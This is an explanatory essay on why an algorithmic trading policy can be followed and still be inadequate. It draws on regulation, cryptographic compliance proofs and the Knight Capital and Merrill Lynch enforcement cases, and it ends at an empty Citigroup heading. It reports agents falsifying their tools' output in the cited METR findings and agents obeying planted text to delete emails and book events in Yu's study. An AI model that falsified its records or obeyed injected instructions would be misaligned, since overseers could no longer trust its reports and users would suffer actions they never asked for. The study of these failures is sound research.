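# Judging whether an algorithmic trading policy is adequate, not only whether it was followed

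## A trading policy and the two questions asked about it

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides at least one feature of an order: whether to send it, when, at what price, for how much, or what to do with it afterwards. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, interprets the term broadly. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) includes programs that pick the price, even if a person has to approve every order before it goes out. It excludes programs that only point out opportunities to a human trader or only choose which exchange receives a finished order. ESMA observes that, under this definition, professional trading without algorithms has become the exception.

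A trading agent is any software that makes such decisions. Some agents are simple programs that spread a large purchase over a day. Newer ones are built on a large language model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes this newer kind as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and learns from the outcome. Some brokers now let a customer's own agent place and cancel orders (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, *TradeGauntlet*, 2026).

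A trading policy is the set of written and coded rules a firm uses to limit its trading agent. It covers what the agent may do, who may change the rules and when trading must stop. People ask whether the policy was followed and whether it is adequate, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

One question is whether the agent complied with the policy, meaning that its actual conduct stayed within the rules. The other is whether the policy is adequate, meaning that, if followed, it keeps the risk of harm within a stated tolerance while still allowing the legitimate task. The harm may be a loss to the firm, or it may fall on everyone else in the market when a mistaken order moves the price sharply. A reviewer can check compliance against a log, but no log can settle adequacy, because adequacy also concerns orders the agent has not yet sent, in conditions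 that may not yet have occurred.

The words about the legitimate task matter because a policy that blocked every order would prevent all harm but be useless. Nandi and colleagues therefore measured how much harm controls prevent separately from how much they interfere with legitimate trading. In their simulated market, one set of checks removed every conduct alert but also cut one language model's two-sided trading by about 15%.

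A trading agent can comply with its policy and still get poor results. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, examined 2,627 positions that four AI agents opened and closed over six and a half months. Each position had a declared stop, the loss at which the agent was to get out, and 97.5% of the money lost fell within those stops. All four agents followed their rules closely, but one lost money on average over 1,507 trades. The study comes from the company that runs the agents, most of the trades were simulated, and profit is not the same as adequacy. Still, rule-following alone would not have distinguished the losing agent from the winning ones.

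### How an order reaches the exchange

Suppose a fund wants to buy 60,000 shares. The full order is called the parent order. The trading agent splits it into smaller child orders to avoid pushing up the price, and decides when to send each one and at what price.

Pre-trade controls automatically check each child order before it leaves the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK trading firms, reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. According to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), many of them run these checks on an internal server, so that an order that breaches a control cannot leave the firm's gateway.

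The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6, requires several checks. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a reference price. Maximum values and volumes block oversized orders, such as one with an extra zero. A message limit caps how many submissions, changes and cancellations the firm may send. A repetition throttle shuts a strategy off after a set number of runs until a designated member of staff turns it back on. ESMA adds that a firm must apply size limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and must keep a running total of the child orders, because an algorithm caught in a loop can send any number of small orders that are each within the limit.

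If the firm is not a member of the exchange, the order next passes through a broker. The European Commission requires the broker's controls to be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change the settings of its controls. The exchange then applies its own checks. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, explains that the trader, broker and exchange limit order size for different reasons. The trader's limit depends on how much risk it will bear, and the broker's depends on its review of that customer. The exchange sets one limit for the whole product to keep out orders large enough to distort the price, and FIA warns exchanges against making it too restrictive. The exchange's limit may therefore be far too loose for a small firm, which is one reason ESMA tells firms not to rely on it alone.

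An order that passes every check either trades at once or waits in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. From then on the firm can only monitor and react. Under the European Commission's rules, monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The rules also require a kill switch, which lets the firm cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, but neither the alert nor the kill switch reverses a completed trade.

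A pre-trade control can be a hard block, which stops an order and cannot be overridden by the trader, or a soft block, which is a warning or temporary stop that the trader may override. If the trading desk can release a blocked order, ESMA does not consider the control a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Traders must also be unable to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Hard blocks are compulsory. ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds, and suggests that overriding one should require a deliberate act, such as re-entering the order. That advice relies on a person handling the order. A soft block probably protects very little if the agent itself can answer the prompt.

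### Who writes the policy and who watches it

The trading desk knows the market and the strategy, but it also makes money from the trades that a limit would stop. ESMA therefore wants the desk to set the controls jointly with the risk and compliance functions, with technical support from IT. Risk staff make sure that the controls are tight enough for the firm's overall limits, and compliance staff make sure that they meet legal requirements. The European Commission requires the firm to separate the desk's tasks from those of the control functions, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

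In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, expects the board or its risk committee to approve the framework for overseeing algorithmic trading (PRA, 2018). It also expects the firm to include responsibility for that trading in a named senior manager's statement of duties. The policy must at least set out the minimum controls, the standards for setting their levels (taking stressed markets into account), the owner of each control and the steps to take after a breach. Under the European Commission's rules, a person designated by senior management must also authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.

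While the agent trades, it is monitored by the trader in charge and by a risk function that does not answer to that trader. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It does not consider an IT department independent either, because the department lacks the standing to challenge the traders. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and a direct line to whoever can operate the kill switch. Once a year, the risk function writes a validation report on the whole arrangement, internal audit checks the report, and senior management approves it.

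The FCA found that some of the ten firms had not properly defined or documented who owned the controls, and that some compliance staff at these firms understood the controls poorly. Such gaps affect adequacy most, because software will keep enforcing a limit that has no owner even though nobody is checking whether the limit is still right.

### Why the firm fixes the policy in advance

A policy is pre-committed when the firm has fixed, approved and recorded it before trading begins, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed during or after trading. In practice, the firm needs a document approved by someone with authority, limits in the code that match the document, and a record of which version was in force at any moment. The European Commission requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, positions, and the number of trading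 venues. The PRA expects an inventory that gives each control's current setting, the values to which staff may move it without permission, and the people who may change it. The firm must be able to identify every material change to the software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

In the study by Naja and colleagues, a configuration flag disabled the execution of stop-losses and profit targets from 13 to 25 August 2026, while the company was moving its infrastructure. Every position still had a declared stop in the log, but the engine no longer acted on it. An auditor comparing the approved document with the declared stops would have found nothing wrong, so the version record has to cover switches and settings as well as text.

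Firms have their own reason to fix limits in advance. A trader is most tempted to raise a loss limit when a position is losing, which is about the worst time to do so. If the limit is already fixed, the request has to go to people with no stake in the trade. Exceptions are possible, but the procedure for making them is part of the policy. The European Commission lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA does not accept a colleague's consent as grounds for overriding a hard block. Staff must first review the limit thoroughly, and risk and compliance must take part in any change.

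A supervisor benefits from having a fixed text of the policy. If the limits changed during the event and nobody kept the earlier ones, the supervisor can't determine whether the agent complied, because nobody can say which limits it had to follow. The supervisor also can't judge whether the policy was adequate, since there is no longer a single policy to assess.

The people who write a trading policy cannot foresee every situation. *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents in changing markets, gives an example. An agent could hold at most 15% of its portfolio in any one asset. It held a permitted amount of the cryptocurrency ether, but the price rose by about 5% and pushed the holding over the limit without any trade. The agent noted in its reasoning that the policy gave no instruction for this case, and it sold ether until the holding was exactly 15%, which was a sensible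 reading of the policy. But in the same round it ordered a 15% holding in a second cryptocurrency and then placed the same order again, on top of the first. When a policy does not cover a case, the agent still does something, and the firm has not approved it in advance.

Firms can avoid some of this drawback, because a pre-committed policy doesn't have to use fixed numbers. ESMA considers it good practice for a firm to update its controls during the trading day, where feasible, as it measures how its own orders affect the market. The policy is still pre-committed if the firm approved and recorded the updating method beforehand, but not if the desk simply chooses a new number when trading is going badly.

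### Four combinations

A policy can be adequate or inadequate, and the agent can follow it or not, which gives four cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| | The agent followed the policy | The agent did not follow the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy was adequate** | A faulty signal calls for fifty times the usual quantity, and the agent's size check stops the order inside the firm. | An engineer disables the position check during an upgrade, and the agent buys five times what the policy allows. |
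| **The policy was not adequate** | The policy caps each order but not the total, and the agent drives the price down 9% with thousands of permitted orders. | The policy has no rule for a frozen price feed, and the agent trades on an hour-old price while also exceeding its size limit. |

After the engineer's mistake, the firm should repair the control and ask who was able to switch it off. After the 9% fall, there is no breach to repair, so the firm has to rewrite the policy. In the bottom right-hand case, the firm may fix the size breach that investigators find and stop there, and the agent will then trade on a stale price again the next time the feed freezes.

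The outcome on the day does not show which case applies. Any of the four can end without loss if the market is calm, and harm will occasionally occur even when an adequate policy is followed, because such a policy still leaves some risk, up to the stated tolerance. The bottom left-hand case is the hardest for a supervisor to spot before something goes wrong, because every compliance record will be clean.

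### The example policy

The following policy is invented. A firm lets a trading agent buy and sell a single stock. The stock's price is $50, and its average daily volume is 2,000,000 shares, worth $100 million.

| Rule | Limit | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | At most 10,000 shares | At most $500,000 per order |
| Order price | Within 5% of the last trade | $47.50 to $52.50 when the last trade was at $50 |
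| Order rate | At most 100 orders a second | The software counts the orders that the agent sends |
| Net position | At most 200,000 shares | At most $10 million, whether the agent has bought more than it sold or the reverse |
| Loss | Trading stops at a loss of $250,000 | A program compares the agent's loss with the limit every 60 seconds |

The limits on size, price, rate and position are pre-trade controls, and the firm has coded all four as hard blocks. The loss rule runs on a timer instead of on each order. The policy contains no other limits. The firm approved and recorded this version before the agent's first trade.

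## What a proof of compliance shows

We can state the difference between compliance and adequacy exactly with a few symbols. An order sequence is the list of every order the agent sends in one trading day, with each order's size, price and time and the state of the market at that moment.

- P is the set of all order sequences that the policy allows.
- H is the set of harmful sequences, such as those that move the price sharply.
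- U is the set of useful sequences, which carry out the legitimate task.
- t is the sequence that the agent actually produced.

Compliance means that the sequence t belongs to the set P. This is a claim about a single sequence that already exists, so it is either true or false.

Adequacy concerns days that have not happened yet. Let T be the sequence the agent will produce on such a day. Nobody knows T in advance, but it has some probability of falling in any given set. The policy is adequate if, provided the agent follows it,

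Pr(T ∈ H ∩ P) ≤ ε  and  w(U ∩ P) ≥ (1 − δ) × w(U).

H ∩ P is the set of sequences that are both harmful and allowed, and ε is the stated tolerance, so the left-hand condition caps the chance that the agent does harm without breaking a rule. The right-hand condition protects the legitimate task. The weight w reflects how often the task requires each useful sequence, and δ is the share of useful trading the firm is willing to lose. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the policy may allow harm on at most one day in a thousand and block at most one useful day in twenty.

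If H and P had no sequence in common, the chance of permitted harm would be zero for every agent, and a reviewer could judge that half of adequacy from the policy's text alone. Few firms can manage this without losing much of U. The example policy doesn't manage it. It lets the agent send twenty orders of 10,000 shares in a fifth of a second, buying 200,000 shares, a tenth of an average day's volume. Suppose such a burst moves the price enough to count as harm. An agent that buys 5,000 shares a day for a pension fund might do this once in 10,000 days, through some fault. An agent that chases sudden price moves might do it once in 50 days. With ε = 0.001, the same policy text meets the tolerance for the pension fund's agent but not for the price-chasing agent.

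Whether the same orders cause harm also depends on market conditions, which can change between morning and afternoon. Other traders may absorb 200,000 shares on a busy day, while 50,000 may be too many in a thin market.

A clean record is limited evidence that harm is unlikely. If an agent trades for 250 days without harm, and the days are independent and equally risky, the record rules out only a daily chance of harm above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That limit is twelve times the tolerance in the example.

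### How auditors and engineers put it

Auditors have long drawn a similar distinction between how a control is designed and how it operates. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets it out in AS 2201, its standard on internal control over financial reporting. A control is designed effectively if, when competent people operate it as prescribed, it meets its objective and can prevent or detect errors or fraud that would materially distort the accounts. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

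Compliance corresponds roughly to operating effectiveness, and the part of adequacy that concerns harm corresponds roughly to design effectiveness. Under the standard, a design deficiency exists if a necessary control is missing, or if a control would not always meet its objective even when it works as designed. A policy that caps each order but not the total has a design deficiency. Design effectiveness has no real counterpart to U, because a control could stop a good deal of legitimate business and still be effective in design.

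Engineers verify a product by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking it against what its users need. A bridge can match its drawings to the millimetre and still be too weak for the lorries that cross it. A proof of compliance is verification, with the policy as the specification.

### Ways of checking compliance

A log that the firm keeps for itself is the weakest evidence, because an agent that can write to its own log can also falsify it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face. METR found that agents had altered the output of their software tools in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

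A reviewer can also replay the log, running each recorded action through the coded rules with the facts available at that moment. But if the firm uses the same code for the replay as for the original check, the replay won't reveal mistakes in that code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into code that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, and avoids this problem by measuring compliance against separate, hand-written rules. In simulated airline customer service, the share of record-changing actions that broke those rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

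In a simulated shop, the corresponding figure with the compiled code switched on was at first 3.3%. An audit then found that the hand-written rules had missed parts of the policy. After the repair, the figure for the same agent conduct was 6.9%.

Signed records make it hard to rewrite a log undetected. In the scheme of Hua and colleagues, a recorder computes a hash of everything logged so far, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It signs the hash after each action and sends it to the user. If the agent's provider later edits the log, the log's hash will no longer match the one the user holds. The scheme assumes that the provider has connected the recorder to every route by which the agent can act, because an order sent by another route isn't logged.

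*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) adds signatures from independent sources. Each source signs one fact on which a decision depends, and each signature names the particular action and expires after a set time. For example, a clearing broker could sign a statement of the agent's current position. The signature proves who vouched for the position, but the broker may still be wrong.

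A proof of compliance doesn't help if the firm can swap the policy. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, therefore proposes that every log entry carry a hash of the policy. Hua and colleagues place hashes of the rule and its settings on a public ledger before the agent starts work, so that the provider can't produce a more lenient version later. A hash protects only the data used to compute it.

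With hardware attestation, a sealed part of a processor runs the program and signs a statement identifying the program. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running software this way takes up to about 30% longer. The reviewer no longer has to trust the firm's system administrators but must trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have extracted keys from such hardware.

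With a zero-knowledge proof, a firm relies instead on mathematics to convince a supervisor that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A firm could in principle prove that an order kept it within its position limit without disclosing the position. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype that proves an agent's request satisfies a policy. The prototype took about 0.35 seconds to produce a proof and 0.31 seconds to check one, including program start-up. At that speed, one prover handling orders one at a time could process about three a second, while the example policy allows a hundred.

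Proving how a model reached its decision takes far more computation than proving that an order was checked. Grigor and colleagues give a figure of about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. For now, this kind of proof is therefore much better suited to the check on an order than to the reasoning behind the order.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that even a perfect proof of authorisation covers only the request the agent committed to, and the agent may then carry out a different one. The market may also move between the proof and the trade. Their formal model ties each proof to a hashed policy version, but their prototype does not yet do so.

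### VeriTrade

Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, a working example of a trading agent that attaches proofs to every trade. It collects prices from the data service CoinGecko and a measure of sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket, asks the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision, and trades on a decentralised exchange. A published identity document lists the agent's configuration: the model, the services, hashes of the code that builds each request and reads each answer, and the keys for checking the proofs.

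The market data passes through a relay in sealed hardware, which attests to what the services returned. The relay can read the data, which is acceptable for public prices. The request to the model contains a secret access key and perhaps a private prompt, so VeriTrade uses a Web Proof for that request. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection without being able to read it and signs a commitment to the messages exchanged. The operator can then disclose selected parts of the messages and keep the key hidden.

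Anyone can combine these proofs to check that the data came from the named services, that the named model answered a request built by the declared code, and that the trade matches the answer. A decision took 5.80 seconds on average over 20 runs. Using the hardware relay for the model too would have cut this to 4.20 seconds. Either delay is tolerable for an agent that occasionally adjusts a portfolio, but the example policy would allow 580 orders in 5.80 seconds.

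VeriTrade proves that a decision matched the declared configuration, but that configuration need not contain any trading limits. An agent with no cap on order size could produce valid proofs while placing ruinous orders. The operator can also withhold some decisions or present an old proof again. That matters for any limit on a total, since a reviewer who sees only nine of ten purchases can't work out the position. The exchange's trade records could supply much of the missing information.

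### Certificates and the choice of rule

VeriTrade's proofs concern where a decision came from. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes certifying that the action itself satisfies a policy, before anyone carries it out. The policy's author writes it as a logical formula, and a compiler turns the formula into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. A range check gives 0 if a value lies within its limits and 1 otherwise. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero.

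Under the example policy's size and price rules, with the last trade at $50, an order for 8,000 shares at $51 passes both checks and scores 0 + 0 = 0. An order for 12,000 shares at $51 fails the size check and scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent cannot produce a valid certificate for it. A certificate identifies the policy, the compiler version, the proposed action and the public data, and includes a short proof that the total score is zero. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work.

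Gabbay says explicitly that such a certificate does not prove that anyone chose the policy wisely or that the compiler is free of bugs. Whether the formula expresses the right requirement is a matter for governance and risk management, and the gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". Salfeld-Nebgen also leaves the correctness of the policy to the organisation that writes it. This seems right, and better engineering won't change it, because a certificate shows that one action lies in P, and no number of certificates can show how much of H also lies there.

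### The written policy and the coded policy

So far P has stood for a single set, but in practice a firm has one set of sequences that its written policy allows and another that its code allows. The board approves the written policy, but a cryptographic proof normally refers to the code, which is what stops orders.

Suppose the example policy's price rule, "within 5% of the last trade", is checked against the last price the agent's data feed delivered. If the feed freezes at $50 while the market falls to $44, the code will accept an order to buy at $50, nearly 14% above the market. The order breaks the written rule, but the firm could still attach a valid proof of compliance to it.

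Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, documents real cases from simulated office work, in which planted text tries to divert an AI agent from its task. Three compiled rules departed from the clauses they were supposed to enforce:

| Action | What the clause required | What the code checked |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a calendar event | The user asked for this event | The user asked for some change |
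| Deleting an email | The user asked for this deletion | The user asked for some change |
| Sending an email | The user named the recipient | The user named any web links in the message |

In earlier tests with the same rules, Yu and colleagues saw an agent send an email, as its user had asked, but also book a calendar event that an attacker wanted. In eight other runs, an agent deleted a total of 37 emails on an attacker's orders. The code allowed all of these actions, and Yu's compliance figures do not include such actions as violations.

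Code can also be stricter than the text. The calendar rule looked for words such as "change" or "schedule", so it blocked a user's request to "add an event". Of 71 training runs that completed the task but broke a coded rule, Yu found 26 in which the forbidden action was the one the user had requested. Yu was using the code's verdicts to train the agent, so the agent could learn a rule's mistakes. Yu advises first replaying an agent's past runs to look for legitimate actions that the code blocks.

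Mistakes of this kind are common when a language model does the translation. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop because the rules could not work as written. One would have required customers to prove their identity before the agent could use the tools that check identity. Automatic checks of a rule's structure caught that sort of error but missed a rule that reversed a clause in a telephone company's policy. The clause told the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the code forbade requests while a bill was overdue. Only a replay exposed the error, by showing that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

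### What a machine can settle

Hua and colleagues call a violation objective if a program can establish it from the record, as with "Never send money to account 183509", and subjective if someone has to interpret it, as with "never send money to people I don't like". Detection also depends on what the record contains. Their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that had one. That rose to 79.8% once the agent software recorded permissions and other relevant facts as structured data, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%.

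Some disputes about compliance can be settled from the record, while others depend on what the policy means. When Yu and colleagues asked a language model to judge actions that their hand-written rules had already classified, it disagreed with the rules on 77 of 159. In 30 cases the record showed that the model was wrong. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 cases depended on what the policy meant, mostly on whether a customer's single "yes" covered several changes or only one. Under the more lenient reading, the airline agent without any safeguards broke the policy in 36.8% of its actions instead of 66.3%. Cryptography cannot establish which reading is right, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide, preferably before trading starts.

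All five rules in the example policy are numerical, so a program can check them once the firm has defined terms such as "last trade". A rule against orders that mislead other traders is harder to check, because a cancelled order could be an attempt to deceive or a change of mind. A firm that wants conclusive proofs of compliance may be tempted to leave such rules out, which would weaken its policy even though its compliance record would improve.

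### What compliance evidence adds to an adequacy review

A reviewer needs evidence of compliance to attribute an outcome to the policy. Suppose the price falls 6% while the agent in the example is selling. If the record shows that the agent sold 200,000 shares within every limit, the fall is evidence against the policy. If the position check was off and the agent sold a million shares, the fall is poor evidence about the 200,000-share limit, and halving that limit would not have prevented it.

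If traders stepped in by hand a dozen times during a quiet quarter, some of the credit for the good outcome belongs to them. Any estimate of the chance of harm that the policy permits should use only the days when the policy was actually in force. For Naja and colleagues' agents, that means leaving out 13 to 25 August, when their stop-losses were switched off.

A reviewer can also learn from the orders that the controls refused. In the airline tests by Yu and colleagues, the rule requiring the customer's confirmation accounted for 61% of 226 refusals. A trading firm could do a similar count to see which limits often stop its agent's orders and which have never stopped one. A limit that has never stopped an order may be far too loose, or it may guard against a rare fault, and the reviewer has to look beyond the log to find out which.

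## The legal standard and four enforcement cases

Financial law requires firms to have adequate trading controls as well as to follow them, though it seldom uses the word "adequate". A firm whose trading agent stayed within every internal limit can still break the law because the limits were poor, even before anyone loses money. US rules require controls that are "reasonably designed", while EU and UK rules require "effective" controls that suit the firm's business. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold, so supervisors have considerable discretion. Their published findings against particular firms are the best guide to how they use it.

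### The American tests

In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to every broker or dealer that trades directly on an exchange or similar system, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

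The SEC's enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the rule requires. A broker with direct market access must document and maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of that access. The controls must systematically prevent orders that would exceed a preset total credit or capital limit for the broker or a customer. They must also prevent erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed appropriate price or size limits, singly or over a short period, or that look like duplicates. At least once a year, the broker must review the controls' overall effectiveness, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, that certification is based on periodic tests of the controls.

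The rule requires a broker to have a size limit but does not specify what it should be. The limit need only be "appropriate", and the system as a whole need only be "reasonably" designed. A control failure is therefore not necessarily a breach, and a broker can breach the rule even when nothing fails if its controls could not have handled a mistake it should have expected.

Rule 206(4)-7 of the Investment Advisers Act requires investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money, to adopt and implement written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act, and to appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. Each year they must review both "the adequacy of the policies and procedures" and "the effectiveness of their implementation". No other financial rule in this area separates the two questions so plainly. But adequacy here means preventing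 breaches of the Act, especially of the adviser's duties to its clients, so a policy could be adequate and still let an agent disturb the market. In 2023 the SEC required advisers to document the yearly review in writing, but in June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the whole package of rules containing that requirement.

### The European and British test

The EU's standard is Article 17(1) of MiFID II, its main directive on financial markets. A firm that trades by algorithm must have "effective systems and risk controls" suitable to its business. Its trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity and operate within appropriate thresholds and limits. The controls must also prevent erroneous orders and any other malfunction that may create or contribute to a disorderly market. Since January 2025, the article has tied resilience and capacity to the EU's law on digital resilience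 in finance.

UK supervisors use almost the same words. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup quotes them from the PRA rulebook, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the same bank quotes the FCA's version, rule MAR 7A.3.2.

Supervisors read this requirement less strictly than it is worded. The wording is stricter than the American test because it omits "reasonably" and says controls must "prevent" erroneous orders, so read literally, a single one that got through would prove a breach. The FCA expects a firm to take reasonable care that its controls match the nature, scale and complexity of its business and the degree of risk in it. ESMA takes a similar view of testing, and says that firms with highly complex trading may need to test more extensively than others. Its 2026 briefing is not binding, and a firm that departs from it does not have to explain why.

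RTS 6, which adds detail to Article 17, requires a maximum order value, for example, but doesn't specify the amount. In terms of the earlier formula, none of these laws gives a figure for ε, the tolerated chance of harm, or mentions δ, the share of useful trading that the firm may lose. A firm has to propose both, at least implicitly, when it sets its limits, and the supervisor then decides whether the result is reasonable or suitable.

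### The attempt to write detailed rules

A legislator could reduce this discretion by writing detailed controls into law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, tried this and gave up.

The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* traces Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US markets plunged and recovered within minutes, and to Knight Capital's losses in 2012. The CFTC asked the industry more than 120 questions in 2013, proposed the regulation in December 2015 and revised it in November 2016. According to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020), the regulation would have required firms that trade their own money by algorithm to register with the CFTC, and would have prescribed pre-trade and other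 risk controls. It would also have required firms to disclose source code without a subpoena.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records the main objections. Commenters thought the proposal was too prescriptive and wanted principles instead, if there had to be a rule. They expected it to make traders, brokers and exchanges run redundant controls, and thought its costs exceeded its benefits. *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (Henderson and Arend, 2020) reports that the commissioners voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw the proposal, and four to one to propose a set of principles in its place.

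The CFTC adopted the principles that December. Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), exchanges must have rules for traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading. They must also put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The principles don't prescribe particular controls, and Henderson and Arend note that an exchange is not automatically liable if a disruption happens anyway. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020) points out another difference from the SEC's rule, which requires the broker, not the exchange, to have reasonably designed controls.

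Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against proposing the principles, asked whether they differed materially from the status quo and warned that undefined terms would confuse the market, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). Commissioner Dan Berkovitz supported the final version but regretted the loss of some features of Regulation AT. Jim Hamilton's blog (2020) quotes him calling the principles "a circumscribed but important first step".

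The complaint about prescription has some merit. Lists of controls go out of date, and a firm that has ticked every item may stop asking whether the controls are adequate and check only that it has complied. But a supervisor who has only a principle to apply may find it hard to fault a firm before something goes wrong. The Knight and Merrill Lynch cases give some evidence on who was right.

### Knight Capital

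Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC, the router had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and never retested the function.

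In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router. The software reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the software. Knight had no written procedure for a second person to check the work.

On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and set off the old Power Peg code. Without its counter, the code kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's engineers tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

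Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, and it lost more than $460 million. Its trades also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Several of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router. One of these kept a parent order's price within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight's written policy set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

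The failure was mostly one of design. The technician made an operational mistake, but the procedure was also badly designed because it relied on one person to set up eight servers correctly, with nobody checking. Knight had also assessed its controls before the market access rule took effect and concluded that they satisfied it. Staff mostly listed the existing controls, confirmed that each worked as intended, and took this to show that the controls were well designed. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

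The chief executive's certificate had a related defect. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but treated it as a violation, since a firm can have a process for reviewing its controls and still have bad controls.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also had to pay an independent consultant to evaluate whether its controls and software development procedures were adequate.

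### Merrill Lynch

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, had the kinds of controls that the market access rule requires but had set them at levels that made them almost useless. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the SEC's order on the legal blog SEC Actions, lists hard blocks based on an order's value, its limit price and possible duplication. When the rule took effect in July 2011, most orders from one unit faced a hard block at $250 million and another at between 5 million and 25 million shares. Senior managers of the business units that earned money from the trading had chosen many of the thresholds.

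The SEC found a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so a single permitted order could equal 63 days of normal trading. The example policy's limit of 10,000 shares is half of one per cent of a day's volume.

The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) counts at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Erroneous orders passed through the controls, and some share prices collapsed, then recovered within seconds. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016) reports that shares of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys fell 99%, and that Google's fell almost 3% in less than a second. Merrill paid the $12.5 million fine. Several exchanges also investigated and found that the firm's controls against erroneous orders were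 "not adequate" at various times between July 2011 and October 2014, according to ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange.

The size limits failed only in their design. A tester who sent an order for 30 million shares would have seen the block stop it and could have recorded a pass. There is also little sign that the high limits were protecting legitimate business, since Merrill cut some of them from 25 million shares to 50,000 after the SEC's investigation began.

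The two cases support different sides of the dispute over Regulation AT. The SEC's rule specifically required a firm-wide capital threshold, and Knight had none that could stop an order, so the SEC could simply point to the gap. Merrill had the listed controls, but they were badly set, and a longer list would not have exposed that. Detailed rules seem to help supervisors deal with missing controls much more than with badly set ones.

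### Citigroup

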